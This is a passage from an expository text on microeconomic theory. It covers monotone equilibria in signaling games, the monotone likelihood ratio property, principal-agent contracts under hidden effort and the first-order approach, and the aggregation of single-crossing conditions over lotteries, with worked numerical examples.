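1. The low type likes s′ at least as much as s, although s′ costs more. The good response must therefore be more likely after s′, so p(s′) > p(s).
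2. Split the move from s to s′ into two steps. First raise the chance of the good response from p(s) to p(s′) while keeping the signal at s. Each type gains p(s′) − p(s) times the value it puts on the good response over the bad one. By the fourth requirement, the high type gains at least as much as the low type.
3. Then raise the signal from s to s′ while keeping the chance at p(s′). By the third requirement, this costs the high type strictly less under either response, and so also on average.
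4. Taking both steps together, the high type gains strictly more from the move than the low type does. The low type's gain is at least zero, so the high type strictly prefers s′ and would not send s.

The proof doesn't use the receiver's payoff, so the result also holds if the receiver has private information or the sender faces many receivers with different tastes.

A game can still have several monotone equilibria. In another example from Liu and Pei, the good response is worth 2 to either type, and sending the high signal lowers the high type's payoff by 1 and the low type's by 1.5. After a high signal, the receiver gains 1 by giving the good response to a high type and loses 1 by giving it to a low type. After a low signal, the receiver never benefits from giving the good response. More than half of senders are low types. In one equilibrium, nobody sends the high signal and nobody gets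 the good response. In another, the high type always sends it, and the low type sends it just often enough that half of those who send it are low types. The receiver is then indifferent and gives the good response with probability three quarters. This is worth 1.5 on average, which exactly offsets what the low type loses by sending the high signal. Criterion D1 removes the first equilibrium because the high type would gain from sending the high signal if the chance of getting the good response were above one half, while the low type would need a chance of at least three quarters.

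With three or more responses, the result can fail if the receiver randomises, because two lotteries over the responses may have no natural ranking. If the receiver never randomises, the result holds for any number of responses, because the response to s′ must be higher than the response to s and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Han, Sam and Shin (2023), in *Monotone Equilibrium in Matching Markets with Signaling*, use this in a market where many senders match with many receivers. They also show that, under the monotone-supermodular condition, a belief passes D1 exactly when the types the receiver considers possible never fall as the signal rises, even across signals that nobody sends.

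Whether the condition is realistic depends on the response. Liu and Pei apply it to a firm that signals quality through its warranty. A longer warranty costs less if the product rarely breaks, and each sale then earns more, so the third and fourth requirements are plausible. The second is less plausible, because a firm with a poor product may lose money on every unit it sells under a generous warranty and then doesn't want more customers. Several empirical studies from the 1980s found that longer warranties often accompany worse products. Liu and Pei suggest that a reversed equilibrium could explain this if the value of a sale to the firm depends on quality, for example through word of mouth, but they show only that this is possible. Other economists attribute the pattern to competition between firms or to buyers' behaviour after the sale.

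## What does the monotone likelihood ratio property add when information or outcomes are noisy?

So far the agent has known its own type exactly, but often it knows less. An oil company, for example, decides how much to spend on drilling after seeing a geological survey that is only a rough guide to how much oil there is. Noise also affects principals who can't see effort and must base pay on output. In both cases, single crossing isn't enough to make behaviour monotone. A higher observation must also be reliable evidence of a higher value of the hidden variable.

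### When is a higher signal better news?

Call the hidden variable the *state*, θ, and let f(s | θ) be the probability or density of the signal s in state θ. The *monotone likelihood ratio property* (MLRP) requires that, for every pair of signals s′ > s and every pair of states θ′ > θ,

f(s′ | θ′)/f(s′ | θ) ≥ f(s | θ′)/f(s | θ).

In words, a higher signal is relatively more likely in a higher state. The property is strict if the inequality is always strict.

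Karlin and Rubin studied this condition, which is equivalent to log f having increasing differences in signal and state. Economists call such a density *log-supermodular*. If the signal s is normal with mean θ and variance σ², then log f is −(s − θ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its cross-partial derivative in s and θ is 1/σ², which is positive, so the MLRP holds.

Some bell-shaped distributions lack the monotone likelihood ratio property. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, give the Student-t distribution as an example. It resembles the normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. A reading far above the centre is therefore probably due to noise and about as likely in one state as in another, which makes it weaker evidence of a high state than a moderately high reading.

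Milgrom (1981) showed in *Good News and Bad News* that higher signals are always more favourable exactly when the strict MLRP holds. One signal is more favourable than another if, whatever an observer believed beforehand, it leaves them with strictly higher beliefs in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, unless they were already certain of the state. One set of beliefs dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every threshold.

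To see why, take two signals s′ > s and a threshold t with some chance of a state on either side. For any state θ at or below t and any state θ′ above it, the strict MLRP gives

f(s | θ′) f(s′ | θ) < f(s′ | θ′) f(s | θ).

Multiplying both sides by the prior probabilities of θ and θ′ and summing over all such pairs shows, by Bayes' rule, that the odds of a state above t are higher after s′ than after s. This holds at every threshold, as dominance requires. For the converse, if an observer thinks only two states are possible and equally likely, the observer's odds after a signal equal the likelihood ratio. If that ratio doesn't rise, the higher signal isn't better news.

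Even if higher states produce higher signals on the whole, a higher signal can be weaker evidence of a higher state. Suppose a project's result is poor, fair or excellent with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 if its manager works hard, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 if not. Hard work raises the chance of at least a fair result from 0.5 to 0.8 and the chance of an excellent one from 0.4 to 0.5. But an observer who starts at even odds should put the probability of hard work at 29% after a poor result, 75% after a fair one and 56% after an excellent one. The fair result is the strongest evidence of hard work because it is rare otherwise, while an excellent result is fairly common even without hard work.

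Because Milgrom's result holds for every prior, it also applies to people who act as if they held beliefs other than their own. In a simple market for one risky security, risk-averse investors give extra weight to the states in which they end up poor. The security's price equals its expected return under these reweighted beliefs. More favourable news raises that expectation too, and so raises the price.

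Milgrom also showed that if any two signals are either equivalent or comparable, one can number the signals so that the strict MLRP holds. Comparability is the substantive assumption, and it can fail when signals come from different sources. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, observes that drawing at random between sources that each satisfy the MLRP may produce a signal that violates it. For example, one test might give a good result with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 in the low, middle and high states, and another with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Starting from equal beliefs, neither good result is better news than the other, because the first gives a higher chance that the state is not the lowest (8/9 against 5/6), while the second gives a higher chance that it is the highest (2/3 against 4/9).

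### Choosing an action after a noisy signal

Now let the agent choose an action x after seeing the signal but not the state. Its payoff f(x, θ) has the single-crossing property in action and state, so it would choose a higher action in a higher state if it knew the state. Let g(θ | s) be its beliefs after signal s. The agent maximises the expected payoff

V(x, s) = ∫ f(x, θ) g(θ | s) dθ.

Susan Athey developed the central theorem in a 1998 working paper, *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, and published it in 2002. If f has the single-crossing property in action and state and the signal satisfies the MLRP, then V has the single-crossing property in action and signal. By the Milgrom–Shannon theorem, the set of best choices then rises with the signal.

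For the proof, fix two actions x′ > x and let Δ(θ) = f(x′, θ) − f(x, θ) be the gain from the higher one in state θ. Take two signals s′ > s and let r(θ) = g(θ | s′)/g(θ | s). The prior cancels from this ratio, apart from a constant, so r is weakly increasing in θ under the MLRP. Assume every state remains possible after every signal, so that r is positive.

1. By single crossing, there is a state θ₀ such that the gain is zero or negative below θ₀ and zero or positive above it. (If the gain never changes sign, the result is immediate.)
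2. Above θ₀, r(θ) is at least r(θ₀) and the gain is not negative. Below θ₀, r(θ) is at most r(θ₀) and the gain is not positive. Either way, Δ(θ)r(θ) ≥ Δ(θ)r(θ₀).
3. Average both sides using the beliefs after s. The left side becomes the expected gain after s′, and the right side is r(θ₀) times the expected gain after s.
4. So if the expected gain is zero or positive after s, it is after s′ too, and if it is strictly positive after s, it is strictly positive after s′.

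The higher signal puts more weight on the gains relative to the losses, and the proof never compares the sizes of the gains.

First-order stochastic dominance is not enough for this conclusion. Suppose that moving to the higher action gains −2, 3 and 0.5 in three states, in ascending order. The sign changes once, so single crossing holds. Under the beliefs (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the expected gain is −1 + 1.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the agent takes the higher action. The beliefs (0.5, 0, 0.5) dominate these, since they only move probability from the middle state to the top one. But the expected gain is now −1 + 0.25 = −0.75, so the agent takes the lower action, because the gain in the top state is too small to make up for the possible loss.

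The MLRP rules out this change in beliefs because the ratio of the new beliefs to the old is 1, 0 and 5 across the three states, which falls before it rises. If a higher signal instead multiplied the odds of the three states by 1, 2 and 4, the beliefs would become about (0.29, 0.47, 0.24) and the expected gain would rise to 0.94. Under the MLRP, a higher signal can make the middle state less likely only if it also makes the bottom state less likely.

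A modeller can therefore assume more about payoffs or more about information. If the payoff has increasing differences, the gain from a higher action never falls as the state rises, so the expected gain never falls when beliefs improve in the sense of dominance. If the payoff has only single crossing, the modeller needs the MLRP. Athey looks for minimal pairs of assumptions of this kind. The MLRP is minimal here in the sense that if the likelihood ratio falls between two states, one can build a single-crossing payoff for which the theorem fails. That payoff has a loss in the lower state, an expected gain in the higher state that slightly more than offsets the loss, and negligible amounts elsewhere.

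Quah and Strulovici showed that their weaker condition, the interval dominance order, is also preserved under this kind of averaging. In the earlier plant example, demand was either 10 or 12 and single crossing failed. Suppose the firm must build before it knows demand and thinks demand will be 12 with probability q. Each unit of capacity between 10 and 12 earns 0.1 if demand is high and loses 0.2 if it is low, for an expected gain of 0.3q − 0.2. The firm builds 12 units if q is above 2/3 and 10 if it is below, so more optimistic firms build larger plants.

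### Equilibria in which every player's action rises with type

In an auction, each bidder knows its own valuation, or type, but must guess the others' bids. Suppose that whenever the others' bids rise with their types, a bidder's expected payoff has single crossing in its own bid and type. The Milgrom–Shannon theorem then gives this bidder a best reply that also rises with type. To prove that an equilibrium exists, one still has to find rising strategies that are best replies to one another. Athey (2001) did this for games with one-dimensional types and actions. With finitely many actions, a rising strategy is a step function described by the types at which it steps up, so one can search among finite lists of numbers instead of among all strategies. For a continuum of actions, Athey took a limit of such equilibria in finite games, as Su and Xu (2026) recount in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem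 of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*. Reny (2011) used a more powerful fixed-point theorem, which requires only that each player's set of rising best replies can be shrunk continuously to a point within the set. Reny showed that this condition holds whenever such replies exist, which extended the result to much more general types and actions.

Some of these equilibria are implausible. In *Monotone Perfection*, He, Sun and Xu (2025) describe an auction in which the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. One bidder's value lies between 0 and 5, the other's lies between 7 and 8, and bids are whole numbers. In one equilibrium, the first bidder always bids 5 and the second always bids 6. But a bid of 5 can never earn the first bidder anything, and it would lose money if the second bidder mistakenly bid too low. He, Sun and Xu therefore look for monotone equilibria that survive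 small mistakes. Single crossing doesn't guarantee that one exists, and they give a counterexample with two players and two actions each. Increasing differences guarantee existence in games with one-dimensional types and actions and continuous payoffs.

### How pay depends on output when effort is hidden

In hidden-effort problems, the noise comes between the agent's action and what the principal sees. The agent chooses effort e at cost c(e), and output y has density f(y | e). The principal pays w(y). The agent's payoff is u(w) − c(e), where u is concave because the agent is risk averse. The agent refuses any contract worth less than a reservation utility U₀. The principal maximizes expected output minus expected pay.

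If the principal could observe effort, it could demand the effort it wanted and pay a fixed wage. Varying the wage would expose the agent to risk, which the principal would have to compensate the agent for. The fixed wage is a special case of what the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the Borch rule, under which the ratio of the principal's and agent's marginal utilities of money is the same for every outcome.

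When effort is hidden, a fixed wage gives the agent no reason to work. Suppose the principal wants effort e and looks for the cheapest contract that satisfies two constraints:

∫ u(w(y)) f(y | e) dy − c(e) ≥ U₀

∫ u(w(y)) f_e(y | e) dy = c′(e)

The first makes the agent willing to accept the contract. The second is the first-order condition for the agent's choice of effort, which requires that a little more effort raise expected utility from pay by just enough to offset the added disutility.

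Let λ and μ be the multipliers on the two constraints, which measure how much expected pay would rise if the right-hand side of each went up slightly. Now raise the wage at a single output y by a small amount. Expected pay goes up in proportion to f. The extra wage also contributes u′f to the first constraint and u′f_e to the second, which are worth λu′f and μu′f_e to the principal. At the cheapest contract, cost and benefit balance, so f = λu′f + μu′f_e. Dividing by u′f gives

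1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ f_e(y | e)/f(y | e).

Holmstrom derived this formula in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), building on work by Mirrlees. The left side rises with the wage because u is concave. Holmstrom also proved that μ is positive if more effort shifts output upwards in the sense of dominance. So pay rises with output exactly where f_e/f does. This ratio is the derivative of log f with respect to effort. Milgrom showed that it rises with output at every effort level if and only if the MLRP holds, so the MLRP makes pay rise with output.

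With only two effort levels, high and low, the same argument gives

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ[1 − p_L(y)/p_H(y)],

where p_H and p_L are the probabilities of output y under high and low effort. Pay is highest for the outputs that are the strongest evidence of high effort. Holmstrom pointed out, though, that the principal isn't really drawing an inference, since it already knows which effort a rational agent will choose under the contract. It rewards such outputs because the agent would give up some of the chance of reaching them by working less.

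Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.8 under high effort and 0.4 under low effort. High effort reduces the agent's utility by 1, and low effort doesn't reduce it. The agent's utility from a wage w is √w, and its reservation utility is 2. To make high effort worthwhile, the utility from the wage after success must exceed the utility from the wage after failure by at least 1/0.4 = 2.5. The agent's expected utility from pay must be 3, to match the reservation utility and compensate for the effort. The cheapest wages that meet both requirements are 12.25 after success and 1 after failure, which give utilities of 3.5 and 1. Expected pay is 0.8 × 12.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 10.

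If the principal could observe effort, a fixed wage of 9 would be enough to induce high effort. When effort is hidden, the expected wage is higher by 1 to compensate the agent for risk, and this can change which effort level the principal induces. Low effort requires a fixed wage of only 4 but makes success less likely by 0.4. With observable effort, high effort is worth inducing if success is worth at least 5/0.4 = 12.5 more than failure. With hidden effort, the threshold rises to 6/0.4 = 15, so the principal induces low effort if the difference is between 12.5 and 15.

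### When a better result earns less

With two outcomes, the MLRP holds whenever effort makes success more likely, but with three it can fail even though effort improves results. For the earlier project with poor, fair and excellent results, and with the same utility, effort cost and reservation utility, the cheapest contract that induces high effort is as follows.

| Result | Probability under high effort | Probability under low effort | Pay |
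|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Fair | 0.3 | 0.1 | 16.85 |
| Excellent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 11.10 |

A fair result earns the agent more than an excellent one because it is three times as likely under high effort as under low effort, while an excellent result is only 1.25 times as likely. Expected pay is about 10.66.

This contract would be hard to use in practice because an agent who can secretly spoil an excellent result would turn it into a fair one. If the principal requires that pay never fall as results improve, the cheapest contract pays about 13.44 for both fair and excellent results and 0.11 for a poor one. Expected pay rises to 10.78. As with ironing in screening, the principal pools outcomes where it would otherwise pay less for the better one.

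Milgrom gives a more extreme case. Profit equals effort, which lies between 0 and 0.9, plus an extra 1 from luck half the time. A profit of 0.1 can come only from an effort of 0.1 without luck, and a profit of 1 only from no effort with luck, so it is reasonable to pay less for the larger profit. Milgrom concluded that optimal pay can fall as profit rises only if a higher profit can be evidence of lower effort. That conclusion relies on Holmstrom's formula, and therefore on the first-order condition behind it.

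### Why the first-order condition may not be enough

The *first-order approach* replaces the agent's choice of effort with its first-order condition. Even if an effort satisfies this condition, the agent might gain from a large change, such as giving up. Holmstrom had to assume that the agent's best effort was unique, and admitted that this was hard to justify except in specific problems. Mirrlees had already shown, in a paper that circulated from 1975, that the approach is not valid in general.

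The MLRP doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a project either succeeds or fails, and effort e between 0 and 1 makes it succeed with probability 3e² − 2e³. Success becomes more likely as effort rises, so the MLRP holds. But the returns to effort increase up to e = 0.5 and then diminish. Suppose effort e lowers the agent's utility by e, and the principal wants an effort of 0.6. The first-order condition holds at 0.6 only if success gives the agent about 0.694 more utility from pay than failure does. With that reward, an effort of 0.6 is better for the agent than 0.59 or 0.61. But it adds only 0.694 × 0.648 = 0.45 to the agent's expected utility from pay, for a net loss of 0.15, so the agent does better by making no effort. Since no other reward satisfies the first-order condition at 0.6, no contract can induce that effort. In this example, the first-order approach gives the right answer only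 for efforts of at least 0.75.

Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, showed that the approach is valid if the MLRP holds and the distribution function F(y | e), the chance of an output no higher than y given effort e, is convex in effort. Roughly, the second condition means that effort has diminishing returns in raising the chance of exceeding any given output.

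1. Find the cheapest contract that satisfies the agent's first-order condition. By Holmstrom's formula and the MLRP, pay rises with output.
2. Write v(y) = u(w(y)) for the agent's utility from pay. If y₁ is the highest possible output, integration by parts turns expected utility from pay into v(y₁) − ∫ v′(y) F(y | e) dy.
3. Since v′ is not negative and F is convex in effort, this expression is concave in effort. If the cost of effort is convex, the agent's whole payoff is concave, so the effort that satisfies the first-order condition is its best choice.
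4. The contract therefore induces the intended effort. Every contract that does so must satisfy the first-order condition (unless the effort is at the edge of the range), so none can be cheaper.

The first step requires the MLRP, and the third requires convexity. In the example with success and failure, convexity fails because returns to effort increase up to 0.5.

The convexity condition excludes the most common model of noise, because if output is normal with mean e, F is convex in effort only for outputs below the mean. Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, called the condition too restrictive and also pointed out that Rogerson's conditions don't work if the principal observes more than one relevant statistic. Jewitt's alternative restricts the agent's utility function as well as the distribution, so that v(y), the agent's utility from pay,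 is concave in output. Expected utility then has to be concave in effort only for concave v, not for every increasing v. This is easy to satisfy. For example, it holds if output is effort plus luck or effort times luck, because a concave function of output is then concave in effort for any given amount of luck, and so also on average.

In an example from Holmstrom, a repairman's effort e determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down, and the running time y has an exponential distribution. The repairman's utility from pay is 2√w and his cost of effort is e². In the numerical version, the best contract pays (1/4 + y/2)², which gives him utility 1/2 + y from pay. His expected payoff is then 1/2 + e − e², which is concave and highest at e = 1/2, as the principal intends. Rogerson's convexity condition fails for running times above twice the average, but the first-order approach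 still works.

Azevedo and Wolff object that Jewitt's conditions exclude contracts with a minimum wage. If pay is zero up to some output and rises after that, the agent's utility from pay bends upwards where pay starts to rise, so it isn't concave in output. But without a minimum wage, the best contract often doesn't exist. Suppose output is normally distributed and utility is log(w₀ + w), where w₀ is the agent's wealth. Then 1/u′ is w₀ + w, which must be positive, but the right side of Holmstrom's formula falls without limit as output falls, so no wage satisfies the formula when output is low enough.

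With a minimum wage of zero, the formula instead gives an option-like contract that pays nothing up to a certain output and a constant rate per unit above it. Azevedo and Wolff proved that, under the strict MLRP and some further conditions, the first-order approach is valid whenever the agent's reservation utility is high enough. In their main example, output has a standard deviation of $50,000 and the agent starts with $50,000. The approach fails if the agent's outside option is equivalent to losing $1,000, but works at every positive reservation wage they show. An agent with a poor outside option gets a contract that pays nothing until output is close to the target, and may prefer to give up. To attract an agent with a better outside option, the principal has to start paying at much lower outputs, and effort is then worthwhile over the whole range.

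The theorem doesn't give a threshold for the reservation wage, and Azevedo and Wolff found the low thresholds by computing examples. The MLRP is still essential. When they replaced the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which lacks the MLRP, they found a case in which the approach fails at every reservation wage that leaves the principal a profit.

### Falling pay despite the MLRP

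Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, avoided the first-order approach. Their method finds the cheapest contract for each effort under which the agent gains nothing from choosing another, and then compares the efforts. If the principal chooses the utility v(y) that the agent gets from pay, instead of the wage itself, all the constraints are linear and expected pay is convex in those utilities, so standard methods can solve the problem.

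Their analysis also showed that, with finitely many possible outputs, the optimal contract may pay less for a higher output even when the MLRP holds. Ke and Ryan (2017), in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, call this a troubling counterexample.

This can happen when the principal has to stop the agent from working too hard as well as too little. Suppose an employer wants a salesperson to make a medium effort, because pushing customers harder would do damage that doesn't show up in the sales figures. Utility from pay is again √w and the reservation utility is 2.

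| Effort | Cost | Chance of low sales | Chance of medium sales | Chance of high sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Medium | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| High | 1.5 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

The MLRP holds, since higher sales are relatively more likely under higher effort. If the employer considers only how to deter low effort, the cheapest contract pays more for higher sales. But under that contract, the salesperson would prefer high effort to medium effort, because it would bring about 0.88 more expected utility from pay and only 0.5 more disutility from effort. The cheapest contract that deters both low and high effort pays about 0.51 for low sales, 25 for medium sales and 10.80 for high sales.

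The pay formula now has one term for each alternative effort that tempts the agent:

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ_L[1 − p_L(y)/p_M(y)] + μ_H[1 − p_H(y)/p_M(y)].

Here p_L, p_M and p_H are the probabilities of sales y under low, medium and high effort. By the MLRP, the first bracket rises with sales and the second falls, so their sum can rise or fall. This conflict can't arise under the first-order approach, because only very small changes in effort matter and the formula has a single term with a positive multiplier.

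Ke and Ryan proved that the MLRP is enough when output can take any value in an interval, under technical assumptions that don't make the first-order approach valid. The optimal contract then has to deter only one alternative effort, ê. For a risk-neutral principal, the formula becomes 1/u′(w(y)) = λ + δ[1 − f(y | ê)/f(y | e)], which has the same form as the formula for two effort levels, with a single multiplier δ for deterring ê. They attribute falling pay in the finite case to the principal being able to set only a few wages.

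## Why can single crossing fail when players randomise or outcomes are lotteries?

An agent who faces a lottery compares options by expected payoff, so the expected gain from one option over another is a probability-weighted sum of the possible gains. A sum of functions that each change sign at most once may change sign many times. Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, give a simple example. The function sin(s) + 2 is positive for every s and −2 is always negative, so both are single-crossing, but their sum, sin(s), changes sign repeatedly.

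Single crossing can fail even with increasing differences. Suppose three voters have ideal policies of 0, 1 and 2, and a voter with ideal policy θ gets a payoff of −|a − θ| from policy a. Between two certain policies, the gain from the higher one never falls as θ rises. But nobody knows what either of two candidates would do in office. Candidate P would choose 1 with probability 1/2, and −1.5 or 3.5 with probability 1/4 each. Candidate Q would choose −1, 0, 2 or 3 with equal probability. We can compare them by splitting the probability into quarters and matching P's possible policies with Q's.

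| P's policy | Q's policy | P's advantage for voter 0 | For voter 1 | For voter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

P's advantage rises with type in the second row, because P's policy is higher than Q's there, and falls with type in the third row, where P's policy is lower. Only the middle voter gains in both rows, and only the middle voter prefers P.

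Q wins the election by two votes to one, although the median voter prefers P. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2024) proved in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments* that this can't happen if single crossing holds over lotteries as well as over policies with certain outcomes. Everyone on at least one side of the median voter would then agree with that voter, and together they would form a majority.

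The voters have to compare two lotteries, and neither is higher than the other. The problem is easier when an agent chooses between a lower and a higher action without knowing the state. The upward move is then the same in every state, and the gain from it can change sign only from negative to positive in each one.

### Adding up gains across uncertain circumstances

Suppose a firm must make one or two units of a good before it knows the price, which will be 10 with probability 0.7 and 2 otherwise. Its owner bears every loss but keeps only the first 6 of any profit, and an investor takes the rest. A firm with a lower unit cost is a higher type.

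| Unit cost | Gain from the second unit if the price is 10 | Loss if the price is 2 | Loss divided by gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | −0.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −0.2 |

If the owners knew the price, they would all make two units at a price of 10 and one at a price of 2. Single crossing therefore holds in each state. When the price is uncertain, firms with costs of 7 and 6 make two units, while the lowest-cost firm makes only one. At the high price, that firm already earns 5 from its first unit, so its owner can keep only 1 from the second.

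The fourth column gives each firm's break-even odds, meaning how many times likelier the high price must be than the low price before the second unit is worth making. When the high price has probability 0.7, the odds are 2.33, so the second unit is worth making only for the two middle firms.

*Signed-ratio monotonicity*, the condition that Quah and Strulovici introduced, requires that these break-even odds never rise with type. Formally, let f and g be the gains in two states. Whenever f(θ) < 0 < g(θ) and θ′ > θ,

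−f(θ)/g(θ) ≥ −f(θ′)/g(θ′),

and the same must hold with f and g exchanged. Quah and Strulovici proved that if f and g are single-crossing, αf + βg is single-crossing for all non-negative weights α and β exactly when f and g satisfy this condition. The proof follows from the meaning of the ratio.

1. Suppose a lower type weakly gains on average. If neither of its gains is negative, single crossing in each state means that a higher type doesn't lose in either state.
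2. If one gain is negative, the odds must be at least as high as the lower type's break-even odds. The higher type's break-even odds are no higher, so it weakly gains too. If the lower type gains strictly, so does the higher type.
3. Conversely, suppose the break-even odds rise between two types. Set the odds equal to the lower type's break-even odds. The lower type is then indifferent, and the higher type strictly loses, which violates single crossing.

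With more than two states, it is enough to check the condition for every pair. Liu and Pei prove a strict version of this by matching losses with gains. If a type's total gain is at least zero, we can divide its gains so that each loss is matched with a gain at least as large. A higher type then weakly gains on each match, and so in total. The modeller has to check every pair because the relation isn't transitive. In an example from Quah and Strulovici, s² + 1 satisfies the condition with both s³ and e^(−s), but those two don't satisfy it with each other.

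The earlier theorem about noisy signals fits the same pattern, because a higher signal lowers the ratio of probability-weighted loss to probability-weighted gain.

Quah and Strulovici apply their result to a monopolist that chooses output before it knows demand. They show that output rises as marginal cost falls if three conditions hold. First, lower marginal cost must go with lower total cost. Second, in states with higher demand, the price must be higher and respond proportionally less to output. Third, the owner's absolute risk aversion must not rise with wealth. The third condition matters because a fall in cost also makes the owner richer. The owner in the example violates it, because near the cap of 6 the owner has little to gain from a good outcome but still bears the full loss from a bad one. An owner who kept all the profit would have break-even odds of 3, 1.67, 1 and 0.6, which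 fall steadily with cost.

### A link with attitudes to risk

Break-even odds also measure how willing a person is to gamble. One person is less risk-averse than another if, whenever the first prefers a sure outcome to a lottery, weakly or strictly, the second does too. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, proved that lower types are less risk-averse than higher types if and only if two conditions hold:

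- For every pair of outcomes x and y, the gain from y over x is single-crossing in type.
- For each sure outcome y, the gains from y over each of the other outcomes satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity.

The first condition covers each pair in both directions, so all comparable types must rank sure outcomes in the same way. The second compares their willingness to gamble. Suppose a low type values three prizes at 0, 1 and 3, and a high type values them at 0, 1 and 2. Each can take the middle prize for sure or gamble between the other two. If the gamble would have yielded the worst prize, both types gain 1 by taking the sure prize. If it would have yielded the best prize, the low type loses 2 and the high type loses 1. The ratio of loss to gain is therefore 2 for the low type and 1 for the high type. With a 40% chance of the best prize, the gamble has an expected value of 1.2 for the low type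 and 0.8 for the high type. The sure prize is worth 1 to both, so the low type gambles and the high type doesn't.

One of the two proofs by Curello and colleagues takes only a few lines. The gain from choosing a sure outcome over a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the gains from choosing it over each prize. Higher types are more risk-averse exactly when this average is single-crossing for every lottery, and the theorem on weighted sums gives the exact condition for that. *Playing it Safe* (2023), a paper on actions that appeal to risk-averse people, describes signed-ratio monotonicity as a generalised form of increased concavity.

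### Single crossing over all lotteries

In the comparison of risk attitudes, one option is always a sure outcome. When both options are lotteries, usually neither is naturally the higher one. Kartik and colleagues therefore drop the ranking of options. They require that, for any two lotteries, the sign of the gain from choosing one over the other either never falls or never rises as type increases. The types that choose any given option from a menu then form an interval.

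This is a much stronger requirement than single crossing over sure outcomes. In an example from their paper, types θ run from −1 to 1, and three outcomes are worth 0, θ² + 1/2 and 2. Every type ranks the outcomes in the same order. But the middle outcome is worth θ² − 1/2 more than an even chance of the best and worst outcomes, and this difference is positive for types near −1, negative near 0 and positive again near 1.

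Kartik and colleagues proved that single crossing holds over all lotteries if and only if one can write the payoff as

u(a, θ) = g₁(a)f₁(θ) + g₂(a)f₂(θ) + c(θ),

where f₁ and f₂ each change sign in at most one direction and are *ratio-ordered*. Apart from a condition on ties, ratio-ordered means that

f₁(θ)f₂(θ′) ≤ f₁(θ′)f₂(θ) for all θ < θ′,

or that the reverse inequality holds for all such pairs. If f₂ is always positive, this means that the ratio f₁/f₂ moves in one direction with type.

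In this form, only two functions of type interact with the outcome in the payoff. When there is a lowest and a highest type, the reason is as follows.

1. Take three outcomes a₁, a₂ and a₃ and any fourth outcome a. Look for weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, possibly negative, that add up to 1 and make λ₁u(a₁, θ) + λ₂u(a₂, θ) + λ₃u(a₃, θ) equal to u(a, θ) for both the lowest and the highest type. These are three equations in three unknowns, and they have a solution if the first three outcomes are different enough.
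2. Compare two lotteries over the four outcomes. The first gives each outcome a probability of 1/4. The second changes the probabilities of a₁, a₂, a₃ and a by ελ₁, ελ₂, ελ₃ and −ε, where ε is small. By step 1, the lowest and highest types are both indifferent between the two lotteries.
3. The sign of the gain moves in one direction and is zero at both ends, so it is zero for every type in between. The equation in step 1 therefore holds for all types.
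4. Since the weights add up to 1, u(a, θ) equals λ₁[u(a₁, θ) − u(a₃, θ)] + λ₂[u(a₂, θ) − u(a₃, θ)] + u(a₃, θ). The weights depend only on the outcome a and the brackets only on type, which gives the required form.

Ratio ordering then follows from the variety of possible lotteries. The gain from one lottery over another is α₁f₁(θ) + α₂f₂(θ), where α₁ and α₂ are the differences in the expected values of g₁ and g₂. Across all pairs of lotteries, these weights can have either sign. Each type can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point (f₁(θ), f₂(θ)). The sign of the gain depends on which side of the line α₁x + α₂y = 0 the arrow lies. If the functions are ratio-ordered, the arrow turns in only one direction as type rises, through at most half a circle, so it crosses any such line at most once. If the arrow turned back, it would cross the line for some pair of lotteries twice. Signed-ratio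 monotonicity restricts the arrow only where one function is positive and the other negative, because the weights on states can't be negative.

### A shifting mixture of the two extreme types

The theorem is simpler to state when there is a lowest and a highest type. One can then rescale each type's payoff, without changing that type's choices between lotteries, into a weighted average of the lowest and highest types' payoffs. The weight on the highest type's payoff never falls as type rises.

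Under quadratic loss, −(a − θ)², each type's payoff is a weighted average of the lowest and highest types' payoffs, up to a constant. If ideal points run from 0 to 2, type θ puts weight θ/2 on the highest type's payoff. For type 1, the average of −a² and −(a − 2)² is −(a − 1)² − 1, which is type 1's own payoff minus a constant. Under absolute loss, −|a − θ|, any weighted average of the payoffs of types 0 and 2 is a straight line between 0 and 2, so it is either flat there or highest at one end. It therefore can't represent the preferences of type 1, who strictly prefers 1.

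Therefore, if both extreme types prefer one lottery to another, so does every type between them. In the 2019 version of their paper, Kartik and colleagues relate this to a theorem of John Harsanyi about social welfare. If we treat the middle type as society and the other two as its members, single crossing over lotteries requires society to prefer one lottery to another whenever both members do. By Harsanyi's theorem, society's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs.

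### Why quadratic loss is special

Economists often assume that a person's payoff is −|a − θ|^z, where a is the outcome, θ is the person's type and z is positive. If a can be any real number and there are at least three types, single crossing over lotteries holds only if z = 2.

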